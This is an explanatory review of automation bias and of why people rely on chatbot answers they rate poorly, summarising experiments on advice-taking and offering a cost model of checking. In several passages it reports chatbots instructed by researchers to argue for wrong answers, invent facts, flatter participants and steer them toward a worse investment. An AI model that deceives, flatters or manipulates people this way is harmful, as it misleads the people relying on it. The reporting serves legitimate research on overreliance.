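# Automation bias and convenience: why people use chatbot answers they judge to be poor

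## Automation bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and later in medicine, among people working with computerised aids that were right most of the time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT present a related but different case. For example, a student writing up a physics experiment says that chatbots are bad at mathematics, but asks one to calculate the speed of sound from the measurements anyway and pastes the number into the report. The student has not overestimated the chatbot, and still has a low opinion of its mathematics after using its answer.

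The opinion that chatbots are bad at maths is fairly common, but it is harder to explain why people who hold it still use them. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger, 2024), all seven groups of Swedish physics students interviewed said that AI chatbots were not good at maths. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), 20 of 21 school students thought the on-screen warning about ChatGPT's errors referred to mathematical calculations, not invented facts.

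### Where the term comes from

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept of automation bias to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked on cockpit automation in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the machine's signal as a mental shortcut instead of seeking out information themselves.

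Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following incorrect automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the flight computer recommends it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software showed no warning. Chatbot users can make both. Pasting in a chatbot's wrong calculation is a commission error, and missing an awkward clause in a contract because the chatbot's summary left it out is an omission error.

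*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work done with Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and it also gave six directives that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

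Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, occurs when an operator monitors a system less closely than the situation calls for, usually because the system has been working well. Researchers mostly treated the two as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Medical researchers had also taken up the question by then, and a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues collected the clinical studies and supplied one of the standard measures of automation bias.

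### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person believes a system is competent and dependable, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the person thinks of it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and defines reliance as acting on that party's advice. This definition ties trust more closely to action, so the student who pastes the calculation has arguably shown a little trust. Defining trust as a belief separates it more clearly from reliance, which makes the student's case easier to describe. Trust and reliance can diverge under either definition, and the paper cites earlier findings that people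 may accept advice despite reservations about the system giving it.

Survey evidence also suggests that trust and use are only loosely linked. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct relationship between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it, only an indirect one. Students who trusted the chatbot more also tended to find it more useful and easier to use. These results concern intention rather than actual use, so they are only suggestive.

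Everyday language and some research blur the distinction between trust and reliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises its experiments with the percentage of the time that people "trust" a model. This percentage measures reliance, because it counts how often participants ended up with the model's answer. The researchers measured trust, in the sense used here, by separately asking participants what they thought of the advisor.

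Overreliance means acting on an output that is wrong, or on more outputs than the system's accuracy warrants, regardless of the user's opinion of the system. Someone who thinks poorly of a chatbot but uses its answer has overrelied only if the answer was wrong or the chatbot is too inaccurate to be used that much. Their poor opinion may be mistaken or out of date.

### Four combinations of rating and use

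In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people handle automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. These categories depend on how much reliance the automation deserves. Comparing people's behavior with their own opinion of the automation gives different categories.

| | Uses the output | Does not use the output |
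|---|---|---|
| **Good rating** | Sound reliance if the output is right; classic automation bias if it is wrong | Abstention for some other reason, such as a moral objection |
| **Poor rating** | The rating-use gap | Rejection in line with the rating |

In classic automation bias, people rate the system highly, and experimenters often deliberately create that good opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The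 radiologists had good reason to think well of the product, and the usual remedy for this kind of error is to lower people's opinion of the system until it matches the system's real accuracy.

In Skitka's flight experiment, the experimenters told participants that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Participants underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its directives at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. They thought fairly well of it, but less well than of the instruments, and still followed most of its wrong directives. It is unclear whether the more sceptical participants made fewer errors, because Skitka's table of correlations implies that they did and the text states the opposite.

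In a follow-up study, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. With both in plain view, students mostly chose the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors tend not to have looked at the other information, rather than having looked at it and discounted it. If that is right, a low opinion of an aid offers limited protection, because it doesn't help people who never compare the aid with anything else. However, the students made their choices on paper, without the workload of the simulator, and applying the result to chatbots is an inference.

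The student with the physics report belongs in the cell for people who rate an output as poor but use it. Using an output or a system that one rates as poor can be called a "rating-use gap", though this is not an established term. A computing student quoted in *Generative AI in Computing Education* (2023) said that incorrect ChatGPT responses "wouldn't keep me from using it again". Lowering that student's opinion of ChatGPT would change their use little, because the opinion is already low and doesn't drive the use.

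Using a source one rates poorly is sensible when its answers are easy to check and the alternative is no answer at all. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) describes a student who scored zero without ChatGPT and nearly full marks with it, but still distrusted its output afterwards. The students were working in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that tests whether a proof holds. Their distrust did little to limit ChatGPT's usefulness because they could quickly find out when a suggestion was wrong.

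Some of the computer science students interviewed for *It's not like Jarvis, but it's pretty close!* (2023) found that ChatGPT handled mathematical problems badly and went to other sources. Others thought it unethical to use ChatGPT in academic work at all, an objection that can keep people from using a system however good its answers are.

### What a person can rate badly

A poor rating can apply to AI in general ("AI is unreliable"), a particular system ("ChatGPT is bad at maths"), or a particular output ("that number looks wrong"). A person can hold any of these views without the others.

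When people rate a system, they are usually rating it for a particular task. In the interviews for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a computer science undergraduate would not use ChatGPT for anything important in life but trusted it for debugging, because it either fixes the bug or doesn't. A postgraduate was happy to use it for low-risk tasks but would not trust it at all for finding information. To give a single score out of seven, either student would have had to average quite different opinions.

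People can rate a chatbot's answer differently from the chatbot itself. One student in the Swedish physics study got two formulas for the speed of sound from ChatGPT, one giving around 2,000 metres per second and the other about 344, and found the lower figure more reasonable. Accepting 344 after that comparison makes sense, even for someone who thinks ChatGPT is poor at physics. The gap between rating and use is widest when people use an answer they doubt, and much smaller when someone who distrusts AI in general accepts one answer that seems fine.

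This matters when interpreting the evidence because many studies measure only one of the three. Researchers who ask people about their confidence in "AI" and then count how often those people open ChatGPT are comparing confidence in a broad category with use of one product. If participants rate an advisor only at the end of an experiment, their ratings show what they thought of it overall, but not whether they doubted a particular piece of advice when they took it.

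### How researchers measure reliance

In the standard laboratory method, the judge-advisor design, a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees advice, then answers again. Any change in the answer indicates how much the advice influenced the participant. Jones and colleagues adapted this method for chatbots. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and updated their answers. An exit survey asked how often the advisor had been wrong and how likely participants would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Because the same people provided both kinds of data, their ratings of the advisor can be compared with their use of its advice.

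For questions with a fixed set of options, the simplest measure is the switch rate, which is how often the judge moved to the advice when it differed from their first answer. Some of those moves would happen without any advice, because people who are guessing change their minds. Jones and colleagues therefore compared switching in the final conversation with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the judge's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0 for someone who is completely certain. At a confidence of 0.2 it is 0.4, so a switch rate of 40% among people with that confidence would not be evidence that the advice influenced them.

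A switch rate combines changes from wrong answers to right ones with changes from right to wrong. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting only the cases in which wrong advice led a person to abandon a correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues applied this measure to 28 trained pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction in view. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range in the earlier medical studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. This measure separates harm from benefit, but it leaves out people who did not have a correct answer to begin with.

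Numerical answers allow a finer measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. Suppose a person first estimates 100, sees advice of 200, and settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. A negative value means they moved away from the advice, as when a final estimate of 90 gives −0.1. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI help in which the mean was about 0.54. Moving halfway is generally reasonable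 when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers often clip values below 0 or above 1, which can distort the average. The measure also doesn't capture accuracy, since moving from 100 to 140 is a mistake if the true value was 100 and too small a change if it was 200.

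Records of real conversations avoid the artificial set-up, but they cannot show a gap between how users rate answers and whether they use them. Biswas and Lin classified users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% questioned or disputed it. In the rest, users carried on without objecting. These users may have believed the answer, doubted it and used it anyway, or looked it up elsewhere, and these cases look the same in the logs.

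The judge-advisor design has the opposite weakness, because it requires participants to answer before they see any advice. A student who pastes in a chatbot's calculation never made a first estimate, so researchers can't count a switch or compute the weight of advice, even though the student adopted the chatbot's number in full.

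## Experiments in which people follow advice they rate as poor

To detect a rating-use gap, an experiment must measure both what a person thinks of an advisor and whether that person follows its advice. Jones and colleagues measured both, and one of their results looks like a clear case of people following a chatbot they rated badly. Other experiments measure something close to a rating, such as a general preference for human advice or awareness that an advisor has a financial interest. All of these experiments tested people deciding individually, so they offer no direct evidence about groups.

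### A chatbot with a record of wrong answers

In the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, 123 psychology undergraduates at an American university answered the 30 questions. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, each with two possible answers. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the students had to say when it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. In another, they had to say which would have the smoother surface, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The students got 49% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing.

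The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer they assigned, and allowed it to invent facts. They told participants only that they would be talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and that they should think critically about the information it gave.

In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the correct answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how often the advisor was right. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. A second experiment, with 128 students, followed the same procedure, except that participants never learned the correct answers.

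The table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. It also gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation.

| Record in the first four conversations | Adopted the fifth answer, with feedback | Rating, with feedback | Adopted the fifth answer, no feedback | Rating, no feedback |
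|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 4.1 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Half correct | 80% | 3.9 | 88% | 3.9 |
| All wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 89% | 3.9 |

Among participants who received feedback, those whose advisor had been wrong all four times rated it 2.5 out of 7. When asked how often it was wrong, they gave an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 ("rarely") to 7 ("very often"). Yet 61% adopted its next answer. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure, but the baseline for chance switching averaged about 40% on these questions, and the difference was statistically significant.

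Arguably, 40% is too lenient a standard. When a question has two possible answers, advice that is always wrong is useful, because the other answer must be right. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always opposed the participant's first answer, so nobody who expected its record to continue should have switched. However, four conversations is a short record, and the pattern did not continue. The researchers gave the advisor the correct answer to argue for in about half of the fifth conversations, whatever its record, so some participants who followed it ended up with the right answer.

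The record did have an effect, since the advisor that had always been right persuaded 95% of participants. Participants also became more resistant to the bad advisor. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, 56% adopted its answer, but by the fourth only 35% did. The figure rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because participants were less sure of their initial answers. Their confidence had averaged 91% on the questions in the first four conversations, but only 21% on the fifth, for which the researchers picked a question the participant was unsure about.

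### Whether the same people rated it badly and followed it

The rating of 2.5 and the 61% are both averages for a group of 37 people, so the people who followed the advisor could be different from the people who rated it badly. Even so, the followers' average rating was at most about 3.5. That is the average they would need, (2.5 − 0.39 × 1) / 0.61, for the whole group to average 2.5 if the 39% who didn't follow the advisor all gave the lowest possible rating, 1. If any of that 39% gave a higher rating, the followers' average was lower. The followers' average was therefore below the midpoint of the scale, and below the averages of 3.9 and 4.1 for the advisors with better records.

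The averages establish much less about individuals. In the most extreme case, about 82% of the followers could have rated the advisor at exactly 4, the midpoint, and the rest at 1, so only 18% must have followed an advisor they rated below the midpoint. The real share is probably much higher, because the extreme case requires everyone who did not follow the advice to have given the lowest possible rating. Jones and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can count the individuals directly.

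The timing of the ratings is another weakness. Participants rated the advisor after the fifth conversation, when they had already learned whether its last answer was right. A student might have had a middling opinion of the advisor, followed it to another wrong answer, and marked it down afterwards. Other students had just received a right answer, which could have raised their ratings. Asking for a rating just before the fifth conversation would avoid this problem, but it would also remind participants of the advisor's record and might change what they did.

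Participants also seem to have believed many of the answers they adopted. Across all three groups, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards. A person can think an advisor is unreliable and still find its argument about a sourdough starter convincing, especially if they have no firm view of their own. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that people use a source they rate poorly, but weaker evidence that they use an answer they rate poorly. The student with the physics report may be doing the latter.

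Participants also had little at stake, because they earned nothing extra for correct answers. The rating question, however, asked what they would do in a real situation. Someone could accept a doubtful answer in a quiz and still be consistent in saying they wouldn't rely on the same advisor in real life.

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics that helped the chatbot persuade participants. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. After allowing for other tactics, the odds of winning over a participant who disagreed were about 1.8 times as high when the chatbot complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning. Flattery in the chatbot's opening message also predicted success, which suggests that it wasn't just flattering people who were already coming round. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade,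 but those who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were not.

### When participants are sure of their own answer

The third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the advisor to persuade people. For each student's last conversation, Jones and colleagues chose the question the student had most confidently answered correctly, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Students' initial confidence on these questions averaged 95%. The researchers also randomly assigned feedback within this experiment. The first two experiments had taken place at different times, so differences between their participants could have affected the comparison between them.

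With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer if the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations, compared with 21% if it had been wrong in all four. The 21% was not significantly above the chance switching rate of about 3% on these questions (p = 0.067), so it is unclear whether an advisor with a record of wrong answers influences people who are sure of their own. The result suggests that the 61% in the first experiment depended heavily on participants being unsure.

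Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the advisor's answer. On the last question, these messages persuaded 17% of participants, compared with 42% for conversations. When feedback had shown the source to be wrong every time, the one-line message persuaded 6%. A source with a bad reputation seems to need an argument to persuade someone who already has an answer. This may not apply to the student who asks a chatbot for the speed of sound, since that student starts without an answer.

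From the four experiments combined, Jones and colleagues estimate that the chatbot would persuade 82% of participants who started with the correct answer and were 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among participants who started with the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%, so confidence made less difference when the chatbot was right. This is encouraging, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, as participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

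### Removing the feedback

When participants never learned the correct answers, the advisor's record made no clear difference to whether they followed its advice. In the fifth conversation of the second experiment, the advisor that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of participants, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. In the third experiment, with confident participants and no feedback, 48% gave up a correct answer for the advisor with the bad record and 38% did so for the one with the good record, a difference that could be due to chance.

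These figures are more dramatic than the 61% in the first experiment, but they are weaker evidence that people follow advice they rate as poor. Students in the second experiment gave the always-wrong advisor 3.9 out of 7, almost exactly the midpoint, where the slider started, so they had no strong opinion of it either way. Their behaviour is closer to ordinary overtrust, in which people follow bad advice because they do not realise how bad the advisor is.

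Participants did report that the always-wrong advisor made errors more often than the always-right one, with average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 on the seven-point scale. They also resisted falsehoods better on questions they felt sure about. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 88% adopted its answer if it was true and 54% if it was false. But resisting several false answers did not make participants more wary of the advisor on the last question.

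Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but needed outside confirmation before they would judge the advisor unreliable. They also suggest that the ratings may have partly followed from the behaviour, since someone who has just rejected two of an advisor's answers might later infer that it was wrong quite often.

Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had made mistakes. Outside the laboratory, people often learn this late or never. A person who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years to find out how it worked, and even then can't be sure how much the advice contributed. However, the experiments compared only prompt, authoritative feedback with none at all. They did not test anything in between, such as a friend's objection or a search result that conflicts with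 the chatbot's answer, though much real feedback is of this kind.

### Chatbots compared with human advisors

In the fourth experiment, some participants had a chatbot advisor, this time GPT-5, and others had a fellow participant with the same instructions to persuade. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online instead of students, and 263 of these adults acted as decision-makers. They all received feedback, and their advisors had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The researchers did not tell them whether their advisor was a human or a chatbot, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot recognised it as an AI.

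Across all conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's first answer, which takes no persuasion. In first conversations where the participant and the advisor disagreed, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 50% of the time.

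In the fifth conversation, 90% of participants adopted the answer of a chatbot with a perfect record, compared with 55% for a chatbot that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisors with the same records were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record helped them little, if at all. Participants' ratings of how likely they would be to follow each advisor in real life fell in roughly the same order. The chatbots received 5.4 and 4.0 out of 7, and the human advisors 4.3 and 3.8. Participants rated human advisors with a perfect record slightly above chatbots with a mixed one, but followed the chatbots slightly more. Differences this small could easily be chance.

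This experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people follow chatbots despite a low opinion of them. Participants followed the chatbots more than the human advisors and also rated them more highly. They had some grounds for this, because the chatbots wrote messages about four times as long and were more accurate. When arguing for the correct answer, the chatbots made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisors, who invented claims such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Human advisors could get little credit for a correct answer because they explained it so poorly.

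### Preferring human advice but using AI advice

A person can also have a low opinion of AI advice in general, before seeing any of it. Researchers call a preference for human advisors over algorithmic ones "algorithm aversion". *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes two experiments that tested whether this preference affects how people use advice. The 138 participants in the first experiment and 578 in the second said which kind of advisor they preferred, then played an investment game for real rewards with advice from either an AI or a human. The game lasted 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second.

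*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports that participants made similar use of AI and human advice, even when they preferred human advice. In these experiments, saying they would rather have a human advisor did not protect people from being swayed by an AI one.

However, people who would rather have a human advisor may still consider the AI competent. The results show that people can rely on an advisor they don't prefer, which is a milder claim than that they follow advice they think is bad. The researchers suggest that preference and use are independent, partly because different psychological factors affected each. But participants with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Preference and use may be independent only for people with mild preferences.

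Evidence from a bank also suggests that the source of advice matters. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), researchers worked with a large European savings bank to send customers investment advice, either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, as one would expect if they preferred human advice. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results diverge. Perhaps participants in the game got used to an AI advisor over dozens of rounds, while the bank's customers were making a less familiar kind of decision.

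### Advice from a source with something to gain

Telling people that an advisor has a financial interest should lower their opinion of its advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether it also makes them less likely to follow a chatbot's advice. In an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth, participants first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

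For each contribution, one provider was better, but working out which took some effort. The final value of a contribution of x units is proportional to (x − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee). For a contribution of 50, provider A is better, giving 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 compared with 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 from provider B. For a contribution of 100, B is better, giving 91.2 compared with 89.2 from A. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Both funds follow the same index, so market movements don't change which provider is better.

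The researchers gave some participants a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and told to promote one provider chosen at random. For half of these participants, it was simply an AI advisor. For the other half, it belonged to their bank, and another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which provider they chose. A further group talked to a human advisor, an ordinary participant who earned a commission for steering them to a particular provider. People in this group knew that the advisor's bonus depended on their choice. Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better provider. The table shows how many did so with each kind of advice.

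| Source of advice | When it promoted the better provider | When it promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Human advisor, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the chatbot groups with and without the disclosure differed by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. Disclosure could therefore plausibly have helped by as much as 8 or 9 points, which is still much less than the drop of about 29 points that the chatbot caused. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's ability to sell it.

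The chatbot also swayed the participants who needed help least. Among those who had invested enough for provider B to be the better choice, 88% picked it without advice, but fewer than half did when either version of the chatbot promoted provider A. These investors may have done well on their own partly because provider B had the lower percentage fee, which seems to be the figure that investors learn to compare. If so, many chose correctly without fully understanding why, and a fluent argument about purchase charges could have been enough to change their minds.

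The satisfaction ratings suggest that participants did not distrust the bad advice they followed. Those who received it from the chatbot with no stated interest rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 on average, and those who received it from the bank's chatbot at 3.76. Both groups were fairly satisfied, though a little less so than participants who received good advice. The disclosure probably did not reduce trust much, since suspicion would be expected to lower satisfaction with the bank's chatbot. Participants knew that the bank might gain from their choice, but not how much it would gain or which provider it favoured, so a blunter warning might have worked better.

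In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can reduce trust without reducing compliance. When human advisors admitted to a conflict of interest, people trusted their advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down now meant denying the advisor a benefit or implying that the advisor was biased. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or when someone else disclosed the conflict.

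This is a real gap between opinion and behaviour, but its cause is social and should be weaker with a chatbot, which has no income to lose or feelings to hurt. The Bayreuth results partly fit that expectation. Social pressure should have been strongest for participants chatting with a live human advisor who stood to earn a commission, but these advisors were less successful than the chatbot at promoting the worse provider, so politeness probably doesn't explain the chatbot's advantage. Greubel and colleagues point to its more persuasive arguments. A small additional group of self-described professional financial advisors came closer to matching the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, 38% of participants still chose the better one.

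### High ratings without more influence

People can also rate AI advice highly and not act on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors, which is a large difference for a psychology experiment. The differences in rationality and convincingness were about as large.

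Although participants saw ChatGPT as the better advisor, it did not measurably influence their donations more than a person did. Those who talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who received no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a further analysis found weak to moderate evidence that there was no difference.

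The main reason may be that the advice gave people little to follow. When advisors suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations. ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. If an advisor affirms a plan and the participant carries it out, the donation is the same whether they are following the advice or ignoring it, so the weight of advice is undefined. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. If it had recommended that in conversation, the experiment would have been a much better test of whether highly rated advice influences people.

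The donation result therefore limits any claim that people simply do what chatbots recommend, but it doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues. Their chatbot argued against participants' answers to factual questions, which most participants had little reason to care about. Maier and colleagues' chatbot mostly agreed with people about how to spend their own money, and participants' initial plans strongly predicted what they gave. People may be much easier to persuade about a physics puzzle than about a decision that reflects their values.

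People may still choose to consult an AI that disagrees with them on a matter of value. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. When choosing which advisor to ask, participants picked one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time, more often than either alternative. They were more reluctant to let an AI act on their behalf. For new tasks, they chose none of the three advisors in 38% of cases if the AI would act for them, compared with 12% if it would only be consulted. These were hypothetical choices about which advisor to use, so they do not show whether participants would have followed the opposing advice.

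## Saving effort as a reason to use a poor answer

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants had already answered each question when the chatbot began arguing with them, so following its advice saved them no work. Outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot because they want to avoid the work. They then have a reason to use an answer they doubt, since the effort they save can matter more to them than the errors they risk. A simple model that compares the two can show when using such an answer is worthwhile. The evidence for this model comes from people working alone, and much of it concerns AI systems other than chatbots.

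### The cost of accepting, checking or doing the work

Suppose a student needs a number for a lab report and a chatbot has just supplied one. The student can accept the number unchecked, ignore it and do the calculation, or check it and do the calculation only if the number is wrong. The cost of each option depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the chatbot's answer is right
- q, the chance that the student's own answer would be right
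- L, the loss if the student hands in a wrong answer
- e, the effort of doing the calculation
- v, the verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to find out whether the chatbot's answer is right

The last three need a common unit, such as minutes of the student's time. A loss of 10 then means the student would give up ten minutes to avoid the error.

Accepting the answer takes no effort, but the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is (1 − p)L. Doing the calculation takes effort e, and the student's own mistakes add an average loss of (1 − q)L. Checking takes effort v every time. If the check catches every error, the student must also do the calculation whenever the chatbot was wrong, which adds (1 − p)(e + (1 − q)L) on average.

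The table gives the average costs when p = 0.6, q = 0.9, e = 30 and v = 12.

| Option | Average cost | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | (1 − p)L | 4 | 40 |
| Do the work | e + (1 − q)L | 31 | 40 |
| Check first | v + (1 − p)(e + (1 − q)L) | 24.4 | 28 |

When the loss from an error is 10, accepting the answer is easily the best option, even though the student expects the chatbot to be wrong four times in ten. When the loss is 100, checking is best. The best option changes from accepting to checking at a loss of L = (v/(1 − p) + e)/q, which is about 67 with these values.

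A student can do best by using an answer they think is probably wrong. If p is 0.4, the changeover falls only to about 56. If a wrong answer would mean a loss of 40, the average loss from accepting the answer is 24, compared with 34 for doing the calculation and 32.4 for checking.

If the loss is small enough, the quality of the answer stops mattering. At L = 10, the student is 10 worse off for handing in a number that is certain to be wrong, and 31 worse off for doing the calculation. The student has in effect decided that the task isn't worth half an hour and is filling in the blank. Even a check that took no effort would be pointless, because finding an error wouldn't make the calculation worth doing. With these values, that is true of any loss below e/q, or about 33.

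The model is only illustrative, because its numbers are invented and few people could estimate their own p or q. It also assumes, optimistically, that checks catch every error. If a check catches only half of them, the cost of checking at L = 100 rises from 28 to 40, which is no better than accepting the answer. A student who doubts they could spot a mistake therefore has less reason to check.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes similar models from earlier work, in which people's reliance on a system depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what is at stake. These factors correspond roughly to p, q and L, except that they are perceptions. A chatbot's fluent, confident wording can raise a person's estimate of p without making the answer any more likely to be right.

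### Sensible shortcuts and bias

Accepting a doubtful answer is a sensible shortcut if it would still be the best trade-off between effort and expected loss given the true values of p, L and the other variables, and a bias if the person accepts it out of habit or because they misjudged one of those values. An observer who only sees the student paste in the number can't tell whether it was a shortcut or a bias.

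Suppose a student believes the chatbot is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. If a wrong answer means a loss of 100, the student estimates an expected loss of 10 from accepting the answer and 16 from checking it, and so accepts it. The true expected losses are 40 from accepting and 28 from checking. This is classic automation bias, and a more accurate opinion of the chatbot would fix it.

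Another student correctly believes that the chatbot is right 60% of the time, but puts the loss from an error at 10 when it is really 100. Perhaps the student doesn't realise that next week's experiment depends on the number. This student also accepts the answer when checking it would be better. Lowering their opinion of the chatbot wouldn't help, because they would accept any answer if they thought the loss was only 10. Here the rating-use gap is a mistake about the stakes.

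Habit can produce the same result without any misjudgement. A person may find, over dozens of trivial questions, that checking isn't worth the trouble, and then not check when a question matters. They might estimate the chatbot's accuracy and the stakes well if asked, but nothing prompts them to do so.

A shortcut can also make sense for the person who takes it but harm others. If a manager circulates an unchecked summary that contains a mistake, most of the loss may fall on the people who act on the summary. The model includes only losses that the decision-maker cares about, so people who bear only a fraction of the loss, as members of a group often do, have less reason to check.

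### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

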